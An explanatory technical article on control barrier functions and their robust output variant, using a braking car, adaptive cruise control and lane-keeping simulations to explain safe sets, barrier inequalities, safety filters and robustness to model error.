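# Robust output control barrier functions

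## What does it mean for a controlled system to stay safe?

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical function that engineers use to keep a machine such as a car, drone or walking robot out of dangerous situations. It assigns a number to every condition the machine can be in, and a controller can keep this number from dropping below zero by limiting how fast it falls. The basic theory assumes that the machine's model and present condition are known exactly. A robust output control barrier function (ROCBF) gives the same guarantee when both are inexact, as long as each error stays below a known bound. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues introduced the term in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions From Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2024) and tested the idea on a simulated car with a camera.

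Safety means that bad things never happen, whereas liveness means that good things eventually do. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced this notion of safety for computer programs in 1977, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies the distinction to machines. A machine is safe if it never leaves a chosen set of conditions, while reaching a target is a matter of liveness. A car that stays parked forever is therefore safe in this sense, even though it never reaches a destination.

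### State, input and output

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. Its state $x = (p, v)$ consists of its distance $p$ to the wall, in metres, and its speed $v$ towards the wall, in metres per second. The controller sets the input $u$, which here is the acceleration and is negative when the car brakes. The output $y$ is the sensor data, such as an image from a dashboard camera.

With a dot for the rate of change over time, the motion of the car follows two equations, $\dot p = -v$ and $\dot v = u$. They are a simple case of the general form

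$$\dot x = F(x,t) + G(x,t)\,u .$$

The first term, the drift, is the motion with zero input. The car keeps its speed and the distance shrinks, so $F = (-v, 0)$. The second term is the effect of the input, which changes the speed directly and the distance only through the speed, so $G = (0, 1)$. Systems of this form are called control-affine, meaning the input enters linearly, so braking twice as hard changes the speed twice as fast.

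$F$ and $G$ may be complicated functions of the state, so many machines fit this form. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use it for adaptive cruise control, the driver aid that holds a set speed but slows down behind other traffic. Their state consists of the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them, and their input is the force at the wheels. The drift includes a drag term that grows with the square of the speed, but the model is still control-affine because the wheel force appears only to the first power.

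A real controller must choose its input using only the sensor reading $y = Y(x)$, not the state $x$ itself. Here $Y$ stands for the whole chain from the scene to the reading, and nobody can write it down for a dashboard camera. Lindemann and colleagues therefore use an estimator $\hat X(y)$, which could be a neural network that computes the car's position from the picture, and approximate models $\hat F$ and $\hat G$ of the dynamics. Each has a known error bound, with $\Delta_X$ for the estimate, $\Delta_F$ for the drift and $\Delta_G$ for the effect of the input. They also assume that every output corresponds to exactly one state. A single photograph doesn't satisfy this assumption because it shows the car's position but not its speed, though a short sequence of photographs can.

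### Allowed states and states that can be kept

Engineers usually start from a specification, such as a minimum distance to every obstacle. The states that meet it form the geometric safe set $S$. For the car and the wall, $S$ contains every state with $p \ge 0$.

The set that the controller actually defends is a different one, the safe set $C$. A function $h$ defines it:

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

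States with $h(x) > 0$ form the interior of $C$, and states with $h(x) = 0$ form its boundary. The value of $h$ is a safety margin, though not necessarily in metres. $C$ is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in $C$ stays in $C$ for all later time. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from control invariance, which requires only that some admissible input signal would keep the state in $C$. Control invariance depends on the machine and its limits, while forward invariance also depends on the controller.

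The specification itself, with $h(x) = p$ and $C = S$, does not work as the safe set because it includes states from which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is the maximum deceleration, so the car needs 40 m to stop. If the car is 10 m from the wall, it still meets the specification because it has not touched anything. But even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall at roughly 17 m/s. Derajić (2026) works through the same braking problem in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* and calls such states inevitable collision states.

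The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from the distance:

$$h(x) = p - \frac{v^2}{10} \quad \text{for } v > 0,$$

and $h(x) = p$ when the car stands still or backs away. At 10 m and 20 m/s this gives $10 - 40 = -30$, so the doomed state now lies outside $C$. At the same distance and 10 m/s it gives exactly zero: the car is on the boundary and can just stop in time. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, because each metre the car travels also takes a metre off the distance it still needs. A controller that brakes fully whenever $h$ reaches zero can therefore hold the car in $C$ for good.

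This formula follows a general method that Ames and colleagues describe for cases where the allowed set cannot be kept. The designer chooses an emergency manoeuvre in advance, such as full braking or a swerve, and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest margin the machine would ever have if it began the manoeuvre in state $x$. For the car under full braking, this is the distance left when it stops, $p - v^2/10$. Computing the minimum becomes hard for machines with many state variables.

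As with the wall, a vehicle can be in an allowed state from which a controller cannot keep it safe. Wang and colleagues computed the largest possible safe set for a small vehicle on a race track, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and accelerations of at most 1 m/s². At low speeds the set nearly fills the track. At higher speeds it shrinks away from the edges, because the vehicle needs more room to stop or turn away. In the cruise-control study, Ames and colleagues first defined safety as a time gap of 1.8 seconds to the car in front and put no limit on the wheel force. The simulated car kept its gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. Once they limited the braking force, they needed a smaller safe set, and they derived two. One is as large as possible when the model leaves out drag, but its formula is complicated. The other has a simpler formula but excludes some states from which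 the car could have stayed safe.

So $C$ has to meet two requirements. It must lie inside $S$, or else staying in $C$ would not rule out a collision, and some controller that respects the input limits must be able to keep the state in $C$. Each is trivial to satisfy alone, because $S$ lies inside itself and no trajectory can leave the set of all states. Even together they allow useless sets, such as the states in which the car is parked. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also require $C$ to have a non-empty interior and aim for one with a large volume. The set of parked states has an empty interior, since even the smallest change in speed leads out of it.

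The paper's definition of invariance is stricter than the ordinary one in another way. A single control law, which uses only the output, must keep the state in $C$ for every $F$, $G$ and inverse sensor map within the error bounds. The law must be chosen without knowing which of these is the real one. If the brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s must allow 50 m to stop, even when they deliver 6 m/s² and 34 m would be enough. Robustness therefore leaves the car less room to move, and larger error bounds reduce that room further.

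### Gradients, norms and Lipschitz constants

Four mathematical notions recur in the theory, and the car can illustrate most of them.

The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ lists the rate at which $h$ changes with each entry of the state. For $h = p - v^2/10$ it is $(1, -v/5)$, which at 20 m/s equals $(1, -4)$. An extra metre of distance adds 1 to the margin, and an extra metre per second of speed subtracts about 4. The rate at which $h$ changes as the car moves is the inner product $\langle \nabla h, \dot x \rangle$, which multiplies the gradient by $\dot x$ entry by entry and adds the results. Under full braking at 20 m/s, $\dot x = (-20, -5)$ and the inner product is $-20 + 20 = 0$, which confirms that the margin holds steady. If the car coasts, $\dot x = (-20, 0)$ and the margin falls by 20 per second.

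A norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm of $(3, 4)$ is 5, by Pythagoras. The maximum norm takes the largest absolute value among the entries, here 4, and the sum norm adds the absolute values, which gives 7. For a matrix such as $G$, the matching norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that doubles the first entry of every vector and triples the second has Euclidean matrix norm 3. When the entries of the state have different units, such as metres and metres per second, the norm depends on the choice of units, and so does an error bound stated in that norm.

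The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_\star$ of a vector is the largest inner product it can have with any vector of norm at most 1. Suppose that the model of $\dot x$ is wrong by an unknown vector whose entries are each off by at most 1, so that the error has maximum norm at most 1. When the gradient of $h$ is $(1, -4)$, the worst such error reduces the rate of change of $h$ by $1 + 4 = 5$. This is the sum norm of the gradient, and the sum norm is the dual of the maximum norm. If the error instead has Euclidean norm at most 1, the largest reduction is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

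A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change when its argument changes. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for all pairs of points in the region of interest. The distance to the nearest obstacle has constant 1, since a robot that moves one metre cannot get more than one metre closer. The stopping distance $v^2/10$ has constant 4 for speeds up to 20 m/s. If the speed estimate is wrong by half a metre per second in that range, the computed stopping distance is wrong by at most 2 m. Over all speeds no single constant will do, because the curve keeps getting steeper. Functions of this kind, with a constant near every point but perhaps none for the whole space, are locally Lipschitz.

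Locally Lipschitz dynamics guarantee that each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory, but that trajectory may exist only for a finite time. For example, the solution of $\dot x = x^2$ starting at $x = 1$ grows to infinity in one second. Lindemann and colleagues exclude such cases by defining safety to require that a trajectory stay in $C$ and continue for all time.

### Where the idea comes from

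The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo presented the founding result in May 1942, in a German-language paper on differential equations. He gave conditions under which solutions that start in a set cannot leave it, and his proofs already rely on functions with a Lipschitz constant. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The result did not become widely known, and according to Ames and colleagues, other mathematicians rediscovered it several times, among them Bony and Brezis around 1970.

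The word "barrier" came from optimization, where a barrier function is a penalty that keeps a search away from forbidden regions. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) used the word for a method of checking systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set. Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that finding one proves the system safe, but a certificate applies to a system whose behaviour is already fixed and does not supply a controller.

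Wieland and Allgöwer took that step in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions* (2007) by adding the input. Their condition in effect required an input that keeps $h$ from ever falling, which is stricter than safety needs. The car would have to brake fully even with the wall a kilometre away. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014), Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the condition so that the margin may shrink while it is large but must level off near the boundary. They used a function that grows without limit at the boundary. The 2016 cruise-control study added the form that works with $h$ directly, which ROCBFs build on.

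This work left open how to find $h$. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learned it from recordings of safe behaviour, such as a careful human driver's trajectories, for systems with known dynamics. Much of the same group then developed ROCBFs, which require neither an exact model nor an exactly known state. To allow for errors in the state estimate, they drew on earlier measurement-robust CBFs. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues posted the first version of the ROCBF paper in November 2021, and the journal version appeared in April 2024.

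## How does a control barrier function keep the state in the safe set?

A trajectory can leave the safe set $C$ only by crossing its boundary, where $h(x) = 0$, so Nagumo's condition applies only there. $C$ is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any boundary state, that is, when $\dot h(x) \ge 0$ wherever $h(x) = 0$.

This equivalence needs the gradient of $h$ to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, give an example where it fails without this condition. A point moves left along a line at constant speed, $\dot x = -1$, and $h(x) = x^3$, so $C$ is the right half of the line. The margin changes at the rate $\dot h = -3x^2$, which is zero at $x = 0$. Because the cubic is flat there, Nagumo's inequality holds at the boundary even though the point moves out of $C$. With $h(x) = x$, the same motion gives $\dot h = -1$,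 and the inequality correctly fails.

### Acting only at the boundary, or everywhere

Nagumo's condition suggests a simple controller for the car approaching the wall: let the driver do anything while $h > 0$, and brake fully when $h = 0$. A driver who keeps accelerating would then switch instantly from full throttle to full brakes. The constraint is also active only on an infinitely thin set of states, which makes the controller sensitive to errors in the model and the sensors, as Konda and colleagues point out. At 20 m/s, a computer that checks the margin ten times a second would miss the boundary, because the coasting car loses 2 m of margin between checks. Full braking only holds the margin constant, so the car cannot regain those 2 m.

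If the real brakes are slightly stronger than in the model, braking lifts $h$ just above zero, the throttle comes back on, $h$ falls to zero and the brakes come on again. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. In their cruise-control study, Ames and colleagues note that an earlier method called invariance control risks chattering because it too imposes its condition only at the boundary, which makes its control law discontinuous.

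Wieland and Allgöwer in effect required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout $C$. This removes the sudden switch but is far too strict, because it also makes every smaller set $\{x : h(x) \ge c\}$ with $c > 0$ invariant.

### The barrier inequality

The compromise is a speed limit on the margin, which tightens as the margin shrinks:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an extended class K function, which means it is continuous and strictly increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. Inside $C$, the margin may shrink, and a larger margin may shrink faster. With $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, a margin of 100 m may shrink at up to 50 m per second, and a margin of 10 m at up to 5 m per second.

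For this linear $\alpha$ the proof of invariance takes two lines. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiate along a trajectory:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t} h\right) = e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h + \gamma h\right) \ge 0 .$$

The product never decreases, and at time zero it equals $h(x(0))$. Dividing by $e^{\gamma t}$ gives

$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

A car that starts with 100 m of margin still has at least 37 m after two seconds and 0.7 m after ten. The bound approaches zero but never reaches it.

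For a general $\alpha$, the proof compares $h$ with the fastest decrease that the inequality permits. Let $w$ solve $\dot w = -\alpha(w)$ with $w(0) = h(x(0))$. The comparison lemma states that $h(x(t)) \ge w(t)$ from then on. To prove it, Konda and colleagues use a slightly lower curve $r$, which starts at $w(0) - \varepsilon$ and follows $\dot r = -\alpha(r) - \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. Initially, $h$ is above $r$. If they ever met, then at the first meeting $h = r$, so $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) > -\alpha(h) - \varepsilon = \dot r$. But $h$ cannot come down to $r$ from above if $\dot h > \dot r$ when they meet, so they never meet. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the lemma.

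It remains to show that $w$ stays non-negative. Since $\alpha(0) = 0$, the constant $w = 0$ is a solution, and if $\alpha$ is locally Lipschitz, no other solution can reach zero. A positive $w$ therefore stays positive.

The Lipschitz condition matters here, as the counterexample with $h = x^3$ shows. Its margin obeys $\dot h = -3h^{2/3}$ inside $C$, so the barrier inequality holds there with $\alpha(r) = 3r^{2/3}$. This $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and zero at zero, but it is infinitely steep at zero, and the comparison curve reaches zero in finite time. Konda and colleagues avoid such failures by requiring the inequality on a whole region around $C$, with a suitable comparison function. Their proof then doesn't need the nonzero gradient. The cruise-control study has a shorter proof, which uses the barrier inequality to establish Nagumo's condition on the boundary and then applies Nagumo's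 theorem. This proof needs the gradient condition, which the study left unstated and Ames and colleagues added in their 2019 overview.

If $C$ is closed and bounded and the gradient condition holds, the inequality does not rule out any controller that keeps $C$ invariant, provided the class K function is chosen to suit the controller. For a given controller, let $\alpha(r)$ be the fastest rate at which $h$ falls among all states where $0 \le h \le r$. This rate is finite because $C$ is bounded, and by Nagumo's theorem it is at most zero when $r = 0$. Some class K function therefore lies above $\alpha$, and $h$ satisfies the inequality with that function. The argument can fail when $C$ is unbounded. Ames and colleagues construct a system with $\dot h = x_1 h + 1$, where $x_1$ is a state variable. The set is invariant because $\dot h = 1$ on the boundary. But at any fixed positive value of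 $h$, a sufficiently negative $x_1$ makes $h$ fall arbitrarily fast, so no function of $h$ alone can bound the rate.

### From the inequality to a controller

In a control-affine system the rate of change of $h$ depends on the input. The function $h$ is a control barrier function on a region $D$ that contains $C$ if some extended class K function $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\sup_{u \in U}\ \langle \nabla h(x),\, F(x,t) + G(x,t)u \rangle \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in D,$$

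where $U$ is the set of admissible inputs. The supremum is the best rate of change that the admissible inputs can achieve in state $x$. If $h$ also depends on time, for example because an obstacle moves, its rate of change has an extra term $\partial h/\partial t$, as Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, write it.

The inputs that satisfy the inequality in a given state form the set of safe inputs:

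$$K(x) = \{u \in U : \langle \nabla h(x),\, F(x,t) + G(x,t)u \rangle \ge -\alpha(h(x))\}.$$

For the car with $h = p - v^2/10$, the margin changes at the rate $\dot h = -v - (v/5)u$. Solving the barrier inequality for $u$ gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

$$u \le -5 + \frac{5\gamma h}{v}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when it is 100 m from the wall. At 60 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully. Inside $C$ the acceleration limit never drops below $-5$ m/s², which the brakes can deliver, so $K(x)$ is never empty there and $h$ is a valid CBF on $C$.

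In the 2019 overview's version of the invariance theorem, $C$ is forward invariant if $h$ is a continuously differentiable CBF on $D$, its gradient is nonzero on the boundary of $C$, and the controller is Lipschitz continuous with $u(x) \in K(x)$ throughout $D$. The Lipschitz condition ensures that trajectories are unique.

The theorem's first hypothesis needs checking. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) calls any smooth function whose set $C$ lies inside the geometric safe set a candidate CBF. The candidate becomes valid only when someone shows that $K(x)$ is non-empty under the machine's true input limits. Kim argues that without this check, the theorem only restates its assumption that a safe controller exists. For the car, the full-braking calculation is this check.

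### The safety filter

A safety filter takes an input $k(x)$ that a driver or another controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest safe input:

$$u^*(x) = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\ \tfrac12\|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \nabla h(x),\, F(x,t) + G(x,t)u \rangle \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The objective is quadratic and the barrier constraint is linear in $u$. If the input limits are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

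With one barrier and no input limits, the solution is a formula. Write $q = G^\top \nabla h$ for the effect of the input on the margin, and let

$$\sigma = \langle \nabla h,\, F + Gk \rangle + \alpha(h)$$

be the amount by which the proposed input meets the inequality. Then

$$u^* = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } \sigma \ge 0, \\[2pt] k - \dfrac{\sigma}{\|q\|^2}\,q & \text{if } \sigma < 0. \end{cases}$$

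The correction changes $\dot h$ by $-\sigma$, which makes up the shortfall. Suppose the driver at 60 m and 20 m/s wants to accelerate at 1 m/s². Then $q = -4$ and $\sigma = -20 - 4 + 10 = -14$, so the filter returns $1 - 3.5 = -2.5$ m/s², the limit found above. The correction grows from zero as $\sigma$ falls below zero, so the input no longer jumps. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) derived the formula for $k = 0$ and proved that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz if the functions in it are locally Lipschitz and $q$ is nonzero throughout $D$. Where $q = 0$, the input has no effect on the margin and the formula would divide by zero.

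Several obstacles usually require several constraints, so a solver has to find the nearest safe input. This can be too slow for machines that need new inputs at very high frequencies. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, therefore derive a closed-form expression with different pieces for different regions, and their program detects when the region changes.

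Constraints may also conflict. Kim tested a learned controller for a simulated robot among 20 moving obstacles, over 500 runs. The robot collided in 19.4% of runs without a filter and in 10.8% with one. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that the robot could not satisfy at the same time within its input limits, and to the 0.1-second interval between control updates.

A quadratic program can also include the goal as a constraint. In their cruise-control study, Ames and colleagues describe the goal with a control Lyapunov function, a non-negative function $V$ that is zero at the goal and that the controller should decrease. They add the constraint $\dot V \le -cV + \delta$, where $c$ sets the desired speed of convergence and a penalty keeps the slack $\delta$ small. The barrier constraint has no slack, so when the goal and safety conflict, the controller maintains safety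 and makes less progress towards the goal.

### What the choice of α changes

The function $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. A car set to hold a steady 20 m/s must start to brake when the upper limit on its acceleration reaches zero, which happens at $h = v/\gamma$. The car is then 240 m from the wall with $\gamma = 0.1$ per second, 80 m with $\gamma = 0.5$, and 50 m with $\gamma = 2$. The stopping distance and the safe set are the same in every case. A small $\gamma$ gives early, gentle braking, while a very large one delays braking until the car is almost at the boundary and must brake hard.

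Digital controllers have a similar setting. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses $\alpha(r) = s\,r$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, so the margin may shrink by at most the fraction $s$ in one time step. At $s = 1$ the filter only checks that the next state is still in the set, and it intervenes earlier as $s$ approaches zero.

A steep $\alpha$ gives the machine more freedom far from the boundary, but stopping late takes more force. Kim warns that the required input may then exceed what the machine can deliver. This problem doesn't arise for the car because its $h$ already includes the stopping distance for its brakes, so full braking is enough for any $\gamma$.

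### Starting outside the safe set

If the barrier inequality also holds in a region outside $C$, the state moves back toward $C$ from there. In that region $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive and $h$ must increase. For linear $\alpha$, the bound $h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))e^{-\gamma t}$ still holds, so the deficit $-h$ shrinks at least exponentially. Xu and colleagues use the function that equals $-h$ outside $C$ and zero inside as a Lyapunov function to show that $C$ is asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start near $C$ stay near it and approach it over time. This result requires $C$ to be bounded or the trajectories to exist for all time. Stability matters in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine slightly out of its safe set.

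Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulated an object moving along a line, with a controller that sets its velocity directly. There is a wall at 1 m, and the object should stay at least 3 m from the origin, but its ordinary controller steers it towards a target at 0 m, behind the wall. The filter has $\gamma = 3$ per second. From starting points of 5, 7 and 10 m, the object follows its ordinary controller at first, then slows down to approach the 3 m mark without crossing it. If it starts at 2 m, already too close, the filter moves it away from the wall, at 3 m/s initially and more slowly as it nears the mark.

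A collision can still happen while the state is returning to $C$. Suppose the car keeps $h = p - v^2/10$ but its brakes can deliver 8 m/s². At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, $h = -10$, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the inequality requires braking at 6.25 m/s². If the car brakes only as hard as the inequality requires, $h$ rises toward zero too slowly, and the car hits the wall at between 5 and 6 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped it after 25 m. In Moon's example, the 2 m between the mark and the wall leave room for recovery.

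### When the input appears too late

In the first of Moon's simulations, distance alone works as a barrier function because the input is the velocity, but it fails when the input is the acceleration. For the car, $h = p$ gives $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain $u$. The barrier inequality becomes $v \le \gamma p$, and the input cannot immediately change whether the car satisfies it, so $K(x)$ contains either every admissible input or none.

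The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. Distance has relative degree 1 when the input is velocity and 2 when the input is acceleration. Subtracting the stopping distance makes $h$ depend on speed, so the input appears after one differentiation whenever the car is moving forward.

For machines whose stopping distance is hard to compute, engineers use higher-order CBFs. The construction, as Garg and colleagues present it, starts with $\psi_0 = h$ and defines

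$$\psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \alpha_1(\psi_0),$$

then $\psi_2$ from $\psi_1$ in the same way, and so on until one more differentiation would bring in the input. The controller then applies the barrier inequality to the last function in the chain. If $\psi_1$ stays non-negative, then $\dot h \ge -\alpha_1(h)$, and the earlier proof shows that $h$ stays non-negative too. When every $\alpha_i$ is linear, the result is an exponential CBF. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues use exponential CBFs to make a simulated two-legged robot walk on stepping stones. The swinging foot has to stay inside one circle and outside another, which leaves it no place to land except on the stone.

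For the car with $h = p$ and gains $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the construction gives $\psi_1 = \gamma_1 p - v$ and the input condition

$$u \le \gamma_2(\gamma_1 p - v) - \gamma_1 v .$$

It protects the states with $p \ge 0$ and $v \le \gamma_1 p$, so the permitted speed is proportional to the distance from the wall. At the edge of this set, the car must brake at $\gamma_1 v$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, that is 10 m/s² at 20 m/s, twice what the brakes can deliver. With $\gamma_1 = 0.25$, the brakes suffice up to 20 m/s, but at that speed the car must keep 80 m from the wall, although it could stop in 40 m. The choice of gain therefore affects safety in a distance-based construction, whereas it affected only the driving style when $h$ included the stopping distance.

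The starting speed also matters. Moon and colleagues repeated their simulation with acceleration as the input, $\gamma_1 = 4.5$, $\gamma_2 = 0.5$ and an initial speed of 25 m/s towards the wall. The object hit the wall from starting points of 2 m and 5 m. The 5 m start is beyond the 3 m mark, but the protected set allows a speed of only 9 m/s there. The simulation put no limit on acceleration, so weak braking did not cause the collisions. To prevent them, the paper scales $h$ to equal $-1$ at the wall and replaces it in the constraint with $h/(h+1)$, which makes the required acceleration away from the wall grow without limit as the object approaches it. The object then avoided the wall from both starting points, but only with very high accelerations that a real machine may not be able to produce.

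In *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the same restriction requires the first gain to be at least the initial value of $-\dot h/h$, which was about 2.1 in the paper's robot simulation. The paper also questions the usual rule that a larger gain makes a filter less cautious. The rule does not carry over directly to the higher-order case because the bound on $h$ is then a sum of decaying terms whose sizes depend on all the gains and on the initial state.

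Kim measured how much the gains matter. A disc-shaped robot had to cross a 10 m square with ten round obstacles, in 100 random trials for each setting. With velocity as the input it never collided, even under a naive rule that only checks whether the next step is free of collisions. A robot that can stop instantly is easy to keep safe, so tests on such models are weak evidence for heavier machines. With acceleration as the input, limited to 5 m/s², the naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. The results for a second-order CBF depended on its two gains, which were equal in each test:

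| Both gains | Collisions at a top speed of 1 m/s | Collisions at top speeds of 2 to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 30–33% |
| 4 | 17% | 60–68% |
| 5 | 50% | 74–82% |

In up to 8% of trials, the robot reached a state where no admissible input met the constraints. Kim adds that one collision is enough to show that a setting is invalid, but a row without collisions does not prove its setting safe.

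### Cruise control and lane keeping in simulation

The cruise-control study by Ames and colleagues combines these elements for a car of 1,650 kg. The car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another travelling at 10 m/s, and its desired speed is 22 m/s. It must keep a time gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so $h = D - 1.8\,v_f$, where $D$ is the distance between the cars and $v_f$ is its speed. This $h$ depends on the speed and has relative degree 1. The control Lyapunov function is $V = (v_f - 22)^2$, with $c = 10$ and a weight of 100 on the slack. In simulation, the car reaches its desired speed when the road is clear and settles at the leading car's speed when that car is in the way.

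Without a limit on the wheel force, this $h$ can require uncomfortably hard braking. On the boundary of $C$, a car at 22 m/s behind one at a constant 10 m/s must decelerate at $12/1.8 \approx 6.7$ m/s², ignoring drag. The study then limited acceleration and braking to 0.25 g, about 2.5 m/s², and used two smaller safe sets it had derived for this purpose. Both require at least the distance needed if both cars brake as hard as they can. In the larger set, the required time gap shrinks as the car slows down, while the simpler set keeps the time gap required at the initial speed. If both cars are limited to 0.25 g, the larger set requires 82 m in the situation above and the simpler one 118 m, compared with 40 m under the 1.8-second rule alone.

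Under these limits, the simulated car approached its desired speed more slowly and braked earlier. It kept the time gap and stayed within the force limits throughout, and it followed more closely with the larger safe set than with the simpler one. The study also compared a CBF that uses $h$ directly to the older reciprocal form, which grows without limit at the boundary. Both satisfied all constraints, but the direct form gave a smoother input. Ames and colleagues suspect that the reciprocal function becomes too steep near the boundary. The controller used the same equations as the simulation, so these results do not test what happens when the model is wrong.

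The lane-keeping simulation applies the stopping-distance idea sideways. A car drives along a curved road at a constant 27.7 m/s, about 100 km/h, and the controller sets the steering angle. An American lane is 12 feet wide and a typical car 6 feet, which leaves 3 feet, or about 0.9 m, on each side. The sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.3 g. With $y$ for the distance from the centre of the lane, the barrier function is

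$$h = 0.9 - \operatorname{sgn}(\dot y)\,y - \frac{\dot y^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(\dot y)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the direction of drift and $a_{\max}$ is 0.3 g. The first two terms give the room left on the side towards which the car is drifting, and the last is the distance it needs to stop the drift. At a drift of 1 m/s this is 0.17 m, so the car must be no more than 0.73 m off centre.

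Because $h$ accounts only for the lane edge the car is drifting toward, it can be positive for a car that is outside the lane and moving back in. Ames and colleagues therefore restrict the safe set to states inside the lane and prove that this smaller set is also invariant. A linear controller computed the steering angle from the car's predicted position about 0.7 seconds ahead, and the quadratic program corrected the angle where necessary. Throughout the run, the car stayed within 0.9 m of the lane centre and its acceleration stayed within 0.3 g.

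## How is the condition tightened when the model is inexact?

A safety filter computes the rate of change of $h$ from the model $\hat F + \hat G u$, but the machine follows the true dynamics $F + Gu$. The true rate is

$$\dot h = \langle \nabla h,\, \hat F + \hat G u \rangle + \langle \nabla h,\, (F - \hat F) + (G - \hat G)u \rangle .$$

The filter can compute the first term but not the second. If the second is negative, an input that satisfies the barrier inequality in the model may violate it in reality. Suppose the car with $h = p - v^2/10$ has worn brakes, which deliver 4 m/s² when the controller commands 5. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the car is on the boundary of $C$. In the model, full braking holds $h$ at zero. With the worn brakes, $h$ starts falling at 4 m/s, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

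Engineers often add a buffer to the safe distance. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) point out in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* that the CBF literature offered no way to work out how large the buffer must be.

### How robust is the ordinary condition?

The ordinary barrier inequality is already somewhat robust to model error, because it makes $h$ rise outside $C$. If the model error lowers $\dot h$ by at most $\delta$, then $\dot h \ge -\gamma h - \delta$. The right-hand side is zero at $h = -\delta/\gamma$, so $h$ cannot fall below that value if it starts above it.

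Suppose the road slopes down towards the wall and adds 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. At speeds up to 20 m/s this lowers $\dot h$ by at most 2 m/s, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the margin never drops below −4 m. A 4 m buffer would be enough, but only if the brakes can deliver the 5.5 m/s² that the filter may now command. If they deliver at most 5 m/s², a car that starts on the boundary at 20 m/s hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

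Xu and colleagues proved a general version for systems that satisfy the inequality on an open region around $C$. If the error shrinks to zero fast enough as the state approaches $C$ from outside, $C$ remains asymptotically stable. If the error does not vanish but is small enough, a larger set $\{h \ge -\epsilon\}$ is asymptotically stable instead, and $\epsilon$ grows with the error.

"Small enough" can be a severe restriction. Kolathaya and Ames consider the system $\dot x = -x + x^2u$ with the safe set $x \le 2$. The input $u = 0$ is safe, since the state then decays towards zero. But with a constant disturbance $d$ added to the input, the state at $x = 2$ moves at the rate $-2 + 4d$. A disturbance below 0.5 keeps the state in the set, but $d = 1$ drives it out and on towards infinity, because the disturbance term grows as $x^2$ and the restoring term only as $x$.

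### Subtracting the worst case

Jankovic's robust CBFs of 2018 keep the original set $C$ invariant by requiring the barrier inequality to hold for every disturbance within a known bound. Lindemann and colleagues build the ROCBF on the same principle. In symbols, their known error bounds are

$$\|F - \hat F\| \le \Delta_F \quad\text{and}\quad |||G - \hat G||| \le \Delta_G ,$$

where the triple bars denote the matching matrix norm and both bounds may vary with state and time.

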